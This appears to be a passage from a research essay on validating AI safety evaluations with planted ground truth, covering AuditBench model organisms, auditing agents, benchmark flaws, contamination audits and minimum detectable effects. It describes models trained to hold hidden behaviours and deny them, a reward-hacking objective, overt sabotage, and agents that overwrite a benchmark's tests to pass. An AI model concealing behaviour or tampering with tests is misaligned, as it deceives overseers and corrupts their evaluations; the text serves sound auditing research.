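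Planting the structure in the training data makes it less certain what the trained network represents. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. In the percolation data, copying the target of the nearest known point explains 94% of the variation too, so a network could do well without representing the hidden variables. An SAE that failed to find them in such a network would be correct. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson leave tests of SAEs to future work.

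An experimenter can also keep the activations of a real language model and add one synthetic feature to them. In the refusal experiment, the experimenter could choose a random direction, add it to 1% of the stored activations, train an SAE on the result, and check whether any latent has that direction and is active on the same 1%. Repeating this at several strengths and frequencies would show how recovery depends on each. A feature added at random is unrelated to the text, so it is probably easier to find than a real one. Adding it only to activations from prompts about weapons would be a harder test, because the SAE could merge it with the model's own weapons feature.

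## Models and agents with known behaviour as tests of safety evaluations

A safety audit of a language model ends in a judgement, such as "it flatters its users" or "nothing wrong found", but a real model has no answer key to check that judgement against. Researchers can create one by implanting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. Many call the altered model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Researchers can also test the programs that grade AI agents with known answers, using one solution that has to pass and another that has to fail.

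### Implanting a behaviour

The quickest way to give a model a known behaviour is to prompt it. For example, an experimenter can tell a model to answer like a moral nihilist, and the behaviour lasts as long as the instruction stays in place. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so a prompted model can't show whether an auditing tool detects the effects of training.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used two kinds of training to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more excitable, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One version of PRISM-4 favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives nothing but praise to people who say they are Anthropic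 researchers.

To train on demonstrations, they told another model to behave in the chosen way and collected 3,000 of its conversations. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would act normally elsewhere. To train on synthetic documents, they generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model trained on these texts starts to behave as described when told that it is PRISM-4.

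Many of the trained models admitted to the behaviour when asked. A model that was hiding something might not, so the researchers trained every model again, this time not to confess. They collected conversations in which a model playing PRISM-4 confessed, and rewrote the answers to remove the confession. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They trained the other half with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models.

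### Confirming that it is there

An auditor's failure to find a behaviour counts as a miss only if the model has that behaviour. For each model, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 situations meant to bring out its planted behaviour, and a language model scored how strongly each response showed it. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, a necessary comparison because ordinary chat models also flatter people.

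If the behaviour is supposed to depend on a trigger, the experimenter also has to check how the model behaves without it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They measured how often each model gave that diagnosis in cases that mentioned a woman and in matched cases that did not. A model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would do well on the first measurement but badly on the second, and it would have no bias about women for an auditor to find.

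### Scoring the auditor

AuditBench's auditor, called the investigator agent, is Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target, uses any tool the experimenter has supplied, and submits ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Another model decides whether any guess describes the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

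Ten guesses is a generous allowance, because an auditor could score 29% without ever speaking to the target. It could submit the same list every time, if that list happened to cover flattery, self-promotion, emotional attachment and deference to the user, which are 4 of the 14 behaviours. The real agent scored 35.5% when it could only chat. Comparisons between tools are still fair, since the agent gets ten guesses with each, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind. All 56 models also have a behaviour to find, so the benchmark measures recall and can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

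*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models, but in a much smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two benign ones. Two benign models are weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

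### From human teams to agents

AuditBench builds on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's team gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking (scoring well with the system that rewards it in training, in ways its designers did not intend) and trained it to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. AuditBench took its synthetic documents, its training against confession and two of its tools from this work.

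Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team can't repeat an audit once it has learned the answer, but agents can repeat one as often as the budget allows. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. AuditBench has more behaviours and, more importantly, varies the method of implanting them.

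### What each tool added

Three of AuditBench's tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes what a user might say next. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once.

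| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Detection rates differed greatly between training methods. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours implanted with documents and hidden with SFT, and 82.6% of those hidden with KTO. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have found only about 31% of the behaviours implanted with demonstrations. The tool suits document-trained models especially well because they tend to reproduce the documents when continuing raw text.

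Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group (documents and SFT) and 22.2% of audits of the hardest (demonstrations and KTO). In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool in each group, the standard error of such a difference could be as large as 4 points, so there is no good evidence that any tool helped in the hardest group.

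White-box tools, which read or change the target's activations, followed the same pattern. Together, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. They changed it by less than a percentage point for demonstrations with SFT, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in the two KTO groups.

Some of the gains may come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained with SFT to hide their behaviour, and included those models in the results. One of their two showcase examples, a model implanted with scepticism about AI regulation, is among the 12. The agent detected its behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The other example, a model that praises Anthropic researchers, provides cleaner evidence because it was not in the tuning set. The agent rarely caught it by chatting,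 but scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 of the version trained on demonstrations, because the target kept generating users who said they worked for Anthropic.

### Good evidence, wrong answer

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone by asking a model whether the tool's output pointed to the implanted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and the transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

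In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent from a search that would have worked. In audits where it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found the target's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits with Petri, compared with 60 by chatting, but Petri did much better on deference to users (41 with Petri, 17 by chatting). Steering towards honesty made targets confess to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false confessions.

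In other audits, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target writes code that passes only the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Testing a tool alone misses this problem, because a person who already knows the answer can easily see that such a feature is relevant, whereas the agent has to think of the hypothesis first. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might do so more often, so the gap partly reflects the agent's ability.

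### A bug in the implants

The first set of KTO models had a fault that nobody had planted: after answering, a target would sometimes write the user's next message too. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 2,240 of 11,060 audit transcripts, and all but five of these came from KTO models. They traced it to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test, and the remaining cases were false positives.

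As with LIGO's Big Dog, a test of the analysis had exposed an error in the injection. If the fault had remained, any tool that makes a target speak as the user would have been tested on models that did not properly separate the two roles, which might have affected its score. The implanted models showed the intended behaviour, so checking for that alone would not have caught the fault. Experimenters also have to check for unintended behaviour.

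### Finding side effects

Training that changes one thing in a model often changes others. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that compares a model before and after a change:

1. Give both versions the same prompts, sorted into groups by subject.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 answers from each version and ask it to describe the difference.
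3. Give this description to a second model, along with new answers one at a time, and have it score which version each answer probably came from.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

The measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one version scores higher than a random answer from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

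To test the pipeline against a known answer, Pope and colleagues implanted 36 personas by prompting, four times each. The personas included various political and religious views, an interest in music, and a desire for power. The questions then put to the model covered 35 other subjects. One question for the Hindu persona, for example, was about same-sex attraction, and the pipeline reported that the changed model answered through "a Hindu-dharma lens".

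At least one of the 35 descriptions matched the implanted persona in every run, but this is a weak criterion. If the judge model wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated descriptions as matches, at least one of 35 would match by chance in 83% of runs. The average share of matching descriptions, 65%, is more informative. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 60 descriptions and agreed with it 83% and 77% of the time, and with each other 77% of the time.

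The share ranged from 88% for a desire to influence the world down to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights. Pope and colleagues suspect that the model was reluctant to voice the second view, which would have made the implant weak on most subjects. Recovery was above 99% when the prompts were about the implanted persona itself.

They then applied the pipeline to three real changes: training a Llama model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts directly in a model's weights, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the test.

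| Change | Statements about values and personality (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The model with ten edited facts tended to drift towards politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits changed an answer to Tirana, the Albanian capital, so this side effect has a plausible cause. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change in this model. The pipeline also reported that the model was more willing to justify harm, but nobody has traced this to an edit. A description passes if it helps to tell the two versions apart, but Pope and colleagues point out that not every clause in a passing description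 has to be true. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the scoring model. With two other scoring models, the average number for the edited facts fell from 29 per set of prompts to 14 and 17.

The model made to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong. Its zero in the first column is reassuring, because the pipeline could have reported false differences in 135 groups and reported none. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner null run, since no one knows whether the forgetting changed the answers in those groups.

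The personas were also much easier to detect than the real changes. Their descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for the sentences from the model that forgot Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues scored more answers per description for the subtler changes, 400 instead of 80, which by their approximation lowers the smallest AUC that passes a strict correction from about 0.72 to 0.60. But the recovery rates for the personas don't measure how often the pipeline finds effects this small. A persona that appears in only some of the answers would be a better test.

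### Agents that do nothing

The code that grades an AI agent is also a pipeline, and its simplest null run is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent on tau-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In tau-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent passes these if the company's database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

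An agent that returns an empty reply therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its airline score is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Higher scores are also hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks may have passed every impossible task and only 19% of the possible ones (12 out of every 62), or no impossible tasks and 81% of the possible ones. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would resolve this, and so would requiring the agent to tell the customer why the change can't be made.

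Agents that cheat reveal other flaws in benchmarks. On a few tau-bench tasks, the grader only checks the reply for a certain phrase, so an agent that prints the entire database passes. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes scored 100% without doing any of the jobs.

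### Reference solutions and near misses

A reference solution tests for the opposite fault, a grader that rejects correct work. If the grader doesn't give full marks to a correct solution written by hand, either the task or the grader is broken. The scoring code in Necula's Eurostat study would have failed this test.

The solution should run regularly, because tasks can break after release. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and its web browser section relies on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks and lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. A stored solution would have begun to fail as soon as the sites changed, and that failure is easier to notice than a slightly lower agent score.

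A grader can pass both tests and still accept work that is nearly right. The task in KernelBench is to write fast programs for graphics processors. The benchmark checked these programs on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and layout. Programs that worked only for that arrangement passed, which inflated the rate of correct programs by about 31 points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking, gave credit for one type of attack if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had run it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In both cases, the developers could have found the fault by planting a wrong solution of this kind and seeing it pass. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in all and found faults in the tasks of seven and in the grading of seven.

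### Planting errors for a grader to catch

To test a language model used as a grader, the experimenter can plant one error in each of a set of good answers and count how many errors the grader catches. The test must also include unaltered answers, because a grader that marks everything wrong would catch every error.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in proposals for machine-learning experiments. They had language models write up experiments from prominent papers as proposals of about 1,000 words each. A model then planned one flaw for each proposal, such as letting test data into the training data or tuning one method more than its rival, and edited it into a copy. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Automatic checks discarded the original and its copy if the edit did not change the experiment or if the wording gave the flaw away.

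A reviewing model sees both versions and picks the sounder one, once in each order. Guessing would be right in both orders 25% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in only one order, its explanation in that order named the planted flaw 92% of the time. So it could recognise a flaw and still prefer the flawed version when the order was reversed.

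Graders usually see one answer at a time, which turned out to be harder. When Opus 5 scored each version by itself, it rated the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse this way than in side-by-side comparisons. Telling a model that one of the two designs contained a flaw improved its results, which is a reason to test a grader with the same instructions it will have in real use. The reviewers also tended to treat detailed or conventional procedures as sound, so some errors should be planted in procedures that look thorough.

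A planted error may not actually be an error. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not agree that the change made the experiment clearly worse. Only 66% of the reviewed pairs that three strong models all got wrong were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the answer key. The scores are also weak evidence of how well models detect an average planted flaw, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that were easy for its designers' panel of models.

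### Are implanted behaviours too easy to find?

Implanted behaviour often comes from training on thousands of texts about one subject, whereas ordinary training uses varied data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that such narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that have little to do with the behaviour. They ran the models from before and after narrow training on the same 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about cake baking.

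The tests covered 33 implanted models of several kinds. An agent with access to these traces identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% without asking the model any questions. The best agent without the traces identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so a tool could perform very well on these implants and still find nothing in a model whose fault arose naturally.

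Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. When they removed this constant component, all three models they tried got worse at predicting the training texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, although one of the three models learned the false facts less well.

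AuditBench fits this account. Its models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and half of the conversations in the demonstration training were ordinary. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than natural ones, and they advise testing any tool on models trained in different ways, since no one knows which kind future models will resemble.

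Wang and colleagues disagree about the remedy. In their medical models, the traces were almost absent without any mixing, so there was nothing to repair. Adding chat data did harm instead. In all six comparisons, it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, for instance because the models picked up the chat data's habit of using bullet points. They recommend moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original:

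new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

One model with an age bias gave biased answers as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and these answers became too rare only at q = 0.6 or below. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as q fell.

Their results also complicate the objection, because a crude implant can be harder to find than a realistic one. Training can damage a model so badly that it no longer explains itself. In one published set, models trained to give a one-word decision about buying a car gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Across 19 models with harmless quirks, a tool that reads activations as words revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among the medical models, the tool revealed more about a race bias in models that had kept more of their medical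 accuracy (0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism causes the difference.

Answering this directly would require natural behaviours already established by other means, and there are few. Anthropic's auditing agent surfaced one, a tendency of Claude 4 that the company's report on the model calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The stray user messages in AuditBench's first KTO models are arguably another, since nobody deliberately implanted them and an automated reading of the audit transcripts found them. But they appeared in a fifth of all transcripts, so they show only that an audit can find a natural fault when it is very common.

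## What a null result means once sensitivity is known

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed the fault. The refusal experiment has the same problem. If two models' measured refusal rates differ by 1 point, well within the noise, a reader still needs to know how large a real difference the experiment would probably have found.

### The minimum detectable effect

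Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, defines the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance of detecting. Researchers usually set that chance at 80% and the significance level at 5%. For a difference between two means, the formula is then

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in each group, n is the size of each group, and the square root is the standard error of the difference. An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would not be significant. The true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of estimates to be significant.

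In the refusal experiment, a refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. If both models refuse about 20% of the time, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 1.8 points and the MDE is about 5 points. Halving the MDE takes four times as many prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) solves the same kind of formula for the number of questions, which can help benchmark designers decide how many to write.

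Estimates below the MDE can still be significant, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. A measured difference of 4 points is significant here because it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. True effects below the MDE can also be detected. They are missed more often than found only when they are below about 70% of the MDE, or 1.96 standard errors. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) is too broad in describing effects below the MDE as more often missed than found.

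That paper also gives a version for two models that answer the same questions:

MDE = 2.8 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For refusals, d is the share of prompts that only one model refuses. If the two models' refusals are unrelated, d is 32% and the MDE is 5 points again. If they mostly refuse the same prompts and differ on only 8%, it drops to 2.5 points without a single extra prompt.

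A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests using the standard error actually obtained in an experiment to compute the minimum detectable effect (MDE) afterward. It advises against calculating power from the estimated effect, because for a result that wasn't significant, that power is always below about 50% and so adds nothing to the null result.

Stating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) can change how readers interpret a null result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies AI agents whose tools fail without an error message, reports six control comparisons with differences of less than 3 points. Their MDEs were 17 to 23 points, so the paper warns against treating the conditions as equivalent. One null result in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) was even less informative. For one type of problem, the MDE for a change in prompting was 0.38, but the agents'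 typical error was only 0.28, so even eliminating the error would have been a change smaller than the MDE.

### What a positive control adds

The formula assumes the pipeline measures effects correctly. The faulty join that swaps a quarter of the labels halves every difference but hardly changes the standard error. An experimenter would therefore calculate an MDE of 5 points, but the models would have to differ by about 10 points for the pipeline to detect the difference 80% of the time.

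Planting differences of several sizes among the raw answers would expose this, because recall would reach 80% at 10 points instead of 5. The experimenter could then fix the join, or report that a difference of 10 points would probably have been found. Without a positive control, the experimenter could do neither. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) found no support for its first hypothesis and ruled out two technical explanations, but acknowledges that it ran no positive control and so did not measure how small an effect it could have detected.

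Sometimes the positive control shows that a test has no sensitivity. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much the direction that marks a refusal in a model's activations overlaps with the directions for moral concepts. Little overlap would suggest that refusal is separate from those concepts. The positive control was to score each moral direction against the others. Just before the model OLMo-3 began its answer, these scores were 0.40 to 0.47, below the cut-off of 0.557 obtained from random directions, so a low score for refusal at that point could not show that refusal was separate. The activations there vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap a good deal.

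A measurement must also be able to change. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, the model GPT-OSS-20B refused harmful requests, and starting its reasoning with an excuse for the request reversed 0 of 7 refusals. Zero successes in n trials are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/n, here 43%, so the decision could look irreversible without being so. With a graded series of excuses, the strong ones reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

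The timing of the measurement matters too. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models from scratch, in groups that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch for most of the models. Some trained on a short passage about a real person, and others on a similar passage about an invented one. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had trained on the other. The advantage was 0.039 nats (a unit of prediction error) for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and it appeared in all eight repetitions. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected neither advantage.

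The minimum detectable effects at the end were 0.025 for the invented person and 0.079 for the real one. If the advantage of 0.039 for the invented person had lasted, the experiment would almost certainly have found it, so the models probably did lose most of what they had learned from that passage. The null for the real person is much weaker evidence, because a lasting advantage of 0.044 would have been significant only about one time in three. Speck and Shepard's main measurements compare the weights and general performance of the finished models. They took these measurements after the decay, so they don't read nulls in them as evidence that a single example does nothing.

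### CleanScore's test before the audit

If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, its score may reflect memory as well as skill. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, look for such contamination by comparing each public question with two private rewrites that keep its numbers, facts and answer:

advantage = score on the original − average score on the rewrites

A model that gets the original and one of its two rewrites right has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on that question. A model that has memorised the public wording should have a positive average advantage.

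Rewritten questions can also be harder for reasons other than contamination. Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote control questions that had never been public, rewrote those too, and measured the same gap. They claim contamination only if two intervals exclude zero. The first is for the average advantage, and the second, which is much wider, is for what remains of it after subtracting the control gap, with an allowance of 2 points for differences between the control questions and the benchmark.

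The researchers committed in advance to auditing real models only if their method first detected exposure they had planted and its controls behaved as expected. They trained small models on 1,200 texts, which in one condition included the public wording of 60 of the 120 questions in the test audit. They ran each condition with ten random seeds and compared it with training on unrelated arithmetic questions.

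In SmolLM2-360M, planted exposure raised the average advantage by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the estimated increase was 4.3 points, but the interval included zero, running from −1.8 to 10.4. Training on rewrites instead of the public wording had no clear effect in either model, as intended.

Opoku and Banahene judged that the condition had been met. This was generous, because Qwen was the model they had originally registered and SmolLM2 was the replication. A rule that required a significant result in the registered model would have stopped the audit. But the Qwen result isn't good evidence that the method fails on Qwen. Its runs varied about four times as much as SmolLM2's, and the reported interval implies a minimum detectable effect of roughly 8.5 points, twice the effect they measured.

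They then audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions each from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met the rule. The largest advantage was 4.5 points, plus or minus 5.8. A limit on answer length had cut off up to 41% of one model's arithmetic answers, but reruns with a longer limit led to the same conclusion.

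### How little the claim rule detects

Opoku and Banahene planted advantages in the audit's results to learn what those nulls could rule out. They took questions where a model had done equally well on every version and changed the results for some of them so that only the original was marked right. They then simulated thousands of audits of 200 questions each.

| Planted advantage | GSM8K, first interval alone | GSM8K, full rule | ARC, full rule |
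|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 34% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 64% |

With nothing planted, the full rule made a false claim in at most 0.4% of audits. Because the rule is so cautious, it also flagged a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. It missed so many mostly because there were only 60 control questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC, which left the control gap very uncertain. The researchers have registered, but not yet run, a larger audit with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 controls. In simulations, it detects a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time for every model.

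*CleanScore* also gives minimum detectable effects of 3.5 to 5.8 points for GSM8K, which suggest much better sensitivity than the table does. These figures are half the width of the first interval, or 1.96 standard errors, so an effect of that size has only a 50% chance of being detected. For the usual 80% chance, the minimum would be about 5 to 8 points, and that still leaves out the second interval.

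### What rewriting hides

The simulations assume that seeing a question helps a model only with the original wording. Opoku and Banahene tested this by contaminating four models from different families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the public wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions in the audit, mixed with 900 other texts. The remaining 100 questions served as a control, because fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy on everything. In the first run, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy changed as follows:

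| | Leaked questions | Other questions | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | +15.0 points | −9.0 points | 24.0 points |
| Rewrites the model never saw | +8.5 points | −9.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Advantage | +6.5 points | 0.0 points | 6.5 points |

Scores on leaked questions rose by 25 points with the leaked wording and 19 points with unseen rewrites, averaged over the four models with four training runs each. CleanScore measures only the difference, about 6 points. The models had evidently learned something besides the wording, such as the answer or the steps towards it, which also helped with the rewrites.

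The researchers estimate that the audit misses 76% of the gain, with an interval from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% would mean that a leak helps more with the rewrites than with the original wording. This happened in StableLM-2-1.6B, which gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewrites. The audit's estimate therefore moved slightly in the wrong direction, although the model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked questions.

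Even the tightest nulls in the real audit are weaker if the audit misses part of the benefit. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the upper end of the interval for the advantage is about 5 points. If 76% of the benefit is invisible, the total could be as large as 5/0.24, or about 21 points. If half is invisible, the total could be 10 points, and if all of it is, the audit sets no limit. The invisible share was estimated on small models that saw a concentrated leak three times, so it may be quite different for a large model that saw a question once among billions of texts.

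### A leak that taught the wrong thing

On ARC, the first positive control failed. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 questions to StableLM-2-1.6B and required a gain of at least 5 points on the leaked wording before interpreting any other result. Instead, accuracy fell by 22 points relative to the other questions. Training had seemed normal, with the loss dropping from 1.01 to 0.16.

The leaked texts listed the options and ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A." The scorer checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability after the question, without ever showing it a list of options. The model had learned to favour whichever option came first, which is right about a quarter of the time. Because the run planted no useful contamination, it could not show whether the audit would detect it.

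The researchers' plan ruled out further ARC experiments, but they ran another and disclosed the departure. This time they leaked each question with the text of its correct answer. The model gained 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on the rewrites, so the audit's estimate was −2 points. The ARC rewrites change the question but keep the options word for word, so a memorised answer works equally well on both. When the researchers also reworded the options, the gain was 24 points, and it averaged 20 over four training runs. A null run with the same fine-tuning but no leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain these gains.

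### Three acceptance rates

Contamination audits produce a single verdict for each model. Many interpretability tools instead propose thousands of candidate findings and keep those that pass a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates such a procedure with two kinds of test. A descriptive test checks a property of the candidate itself, and a consequence test checks something that should follow if the claim is true. The paper defines three rates:

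null acceptance rate = empty candidates that pass the descriptive test / all empty candidates

positive acceptance rate = genuine candidates that pass the descriptive test / all genuine candidates

consequence agreement rate = accepted candidates that also pass the consequence test / all accepted candidates

The first two rates are the descriptive test's false positive rate and recall. The third, consequence agreement, leaves out candidates known to be empty. It resembles precision, but it relies on a second test instead of an answer key, so it will be too low if that test misses real effects.

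In a simple case from physics, researchers look for a few variables that summarise a complicated system. They commonly require that the summary predict its own future. A summary that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The five failures were numerical errors. On all 129 systems, it failed a second test of whether the summary preserves measurable quantities.

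In 24 artificial systems with a known good summary, the two tests together accepted all 24 good summaries and none of 72 empty ones. But on the 129 published systems they accepted no real candidate either, so their rejection of the empty summary there is weaker evidence that they can tell good summaries from empty ones.

### Why the similarity score survives rotation

The paper's next case concerns maps between two language models. A researcher fits a linear map from model A's activations to model B's and claims that it shows how A's representation corresponds to B's. A common measure of similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

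CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

A and B are tables of the two models' activations on the same texts, with the averages subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the map at random ruins the claimed correspondence but doesn't change the score, because the map isn't in the formula.

Suppose the two models are identical and have two-dimensional activations. The correct map changes nothing, and CKA is 1. A wrong map rotates every point by 90 degrees, from (x, y) to (−y, x). CKA is still 1, but the squared prediction error is twice the variance of the activations, so the explained variance is 1 − 2 = −1. In the paper's experiments with pairs of Pythia models, a random rotation gave an explained variance of about −0.96.

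The descriptive test accepted a map if either CKA or the explained variance was above 0.5, and it accepted 12 of 20 null maps. The consequence test changed model A's activations at one position, used the map to transfer the change to model B, and compared how the two models' predictions shifted. It rejected all 20 null maps and accepted the genuine map in all four pairs of models.

### When rejecting every null isn't enough

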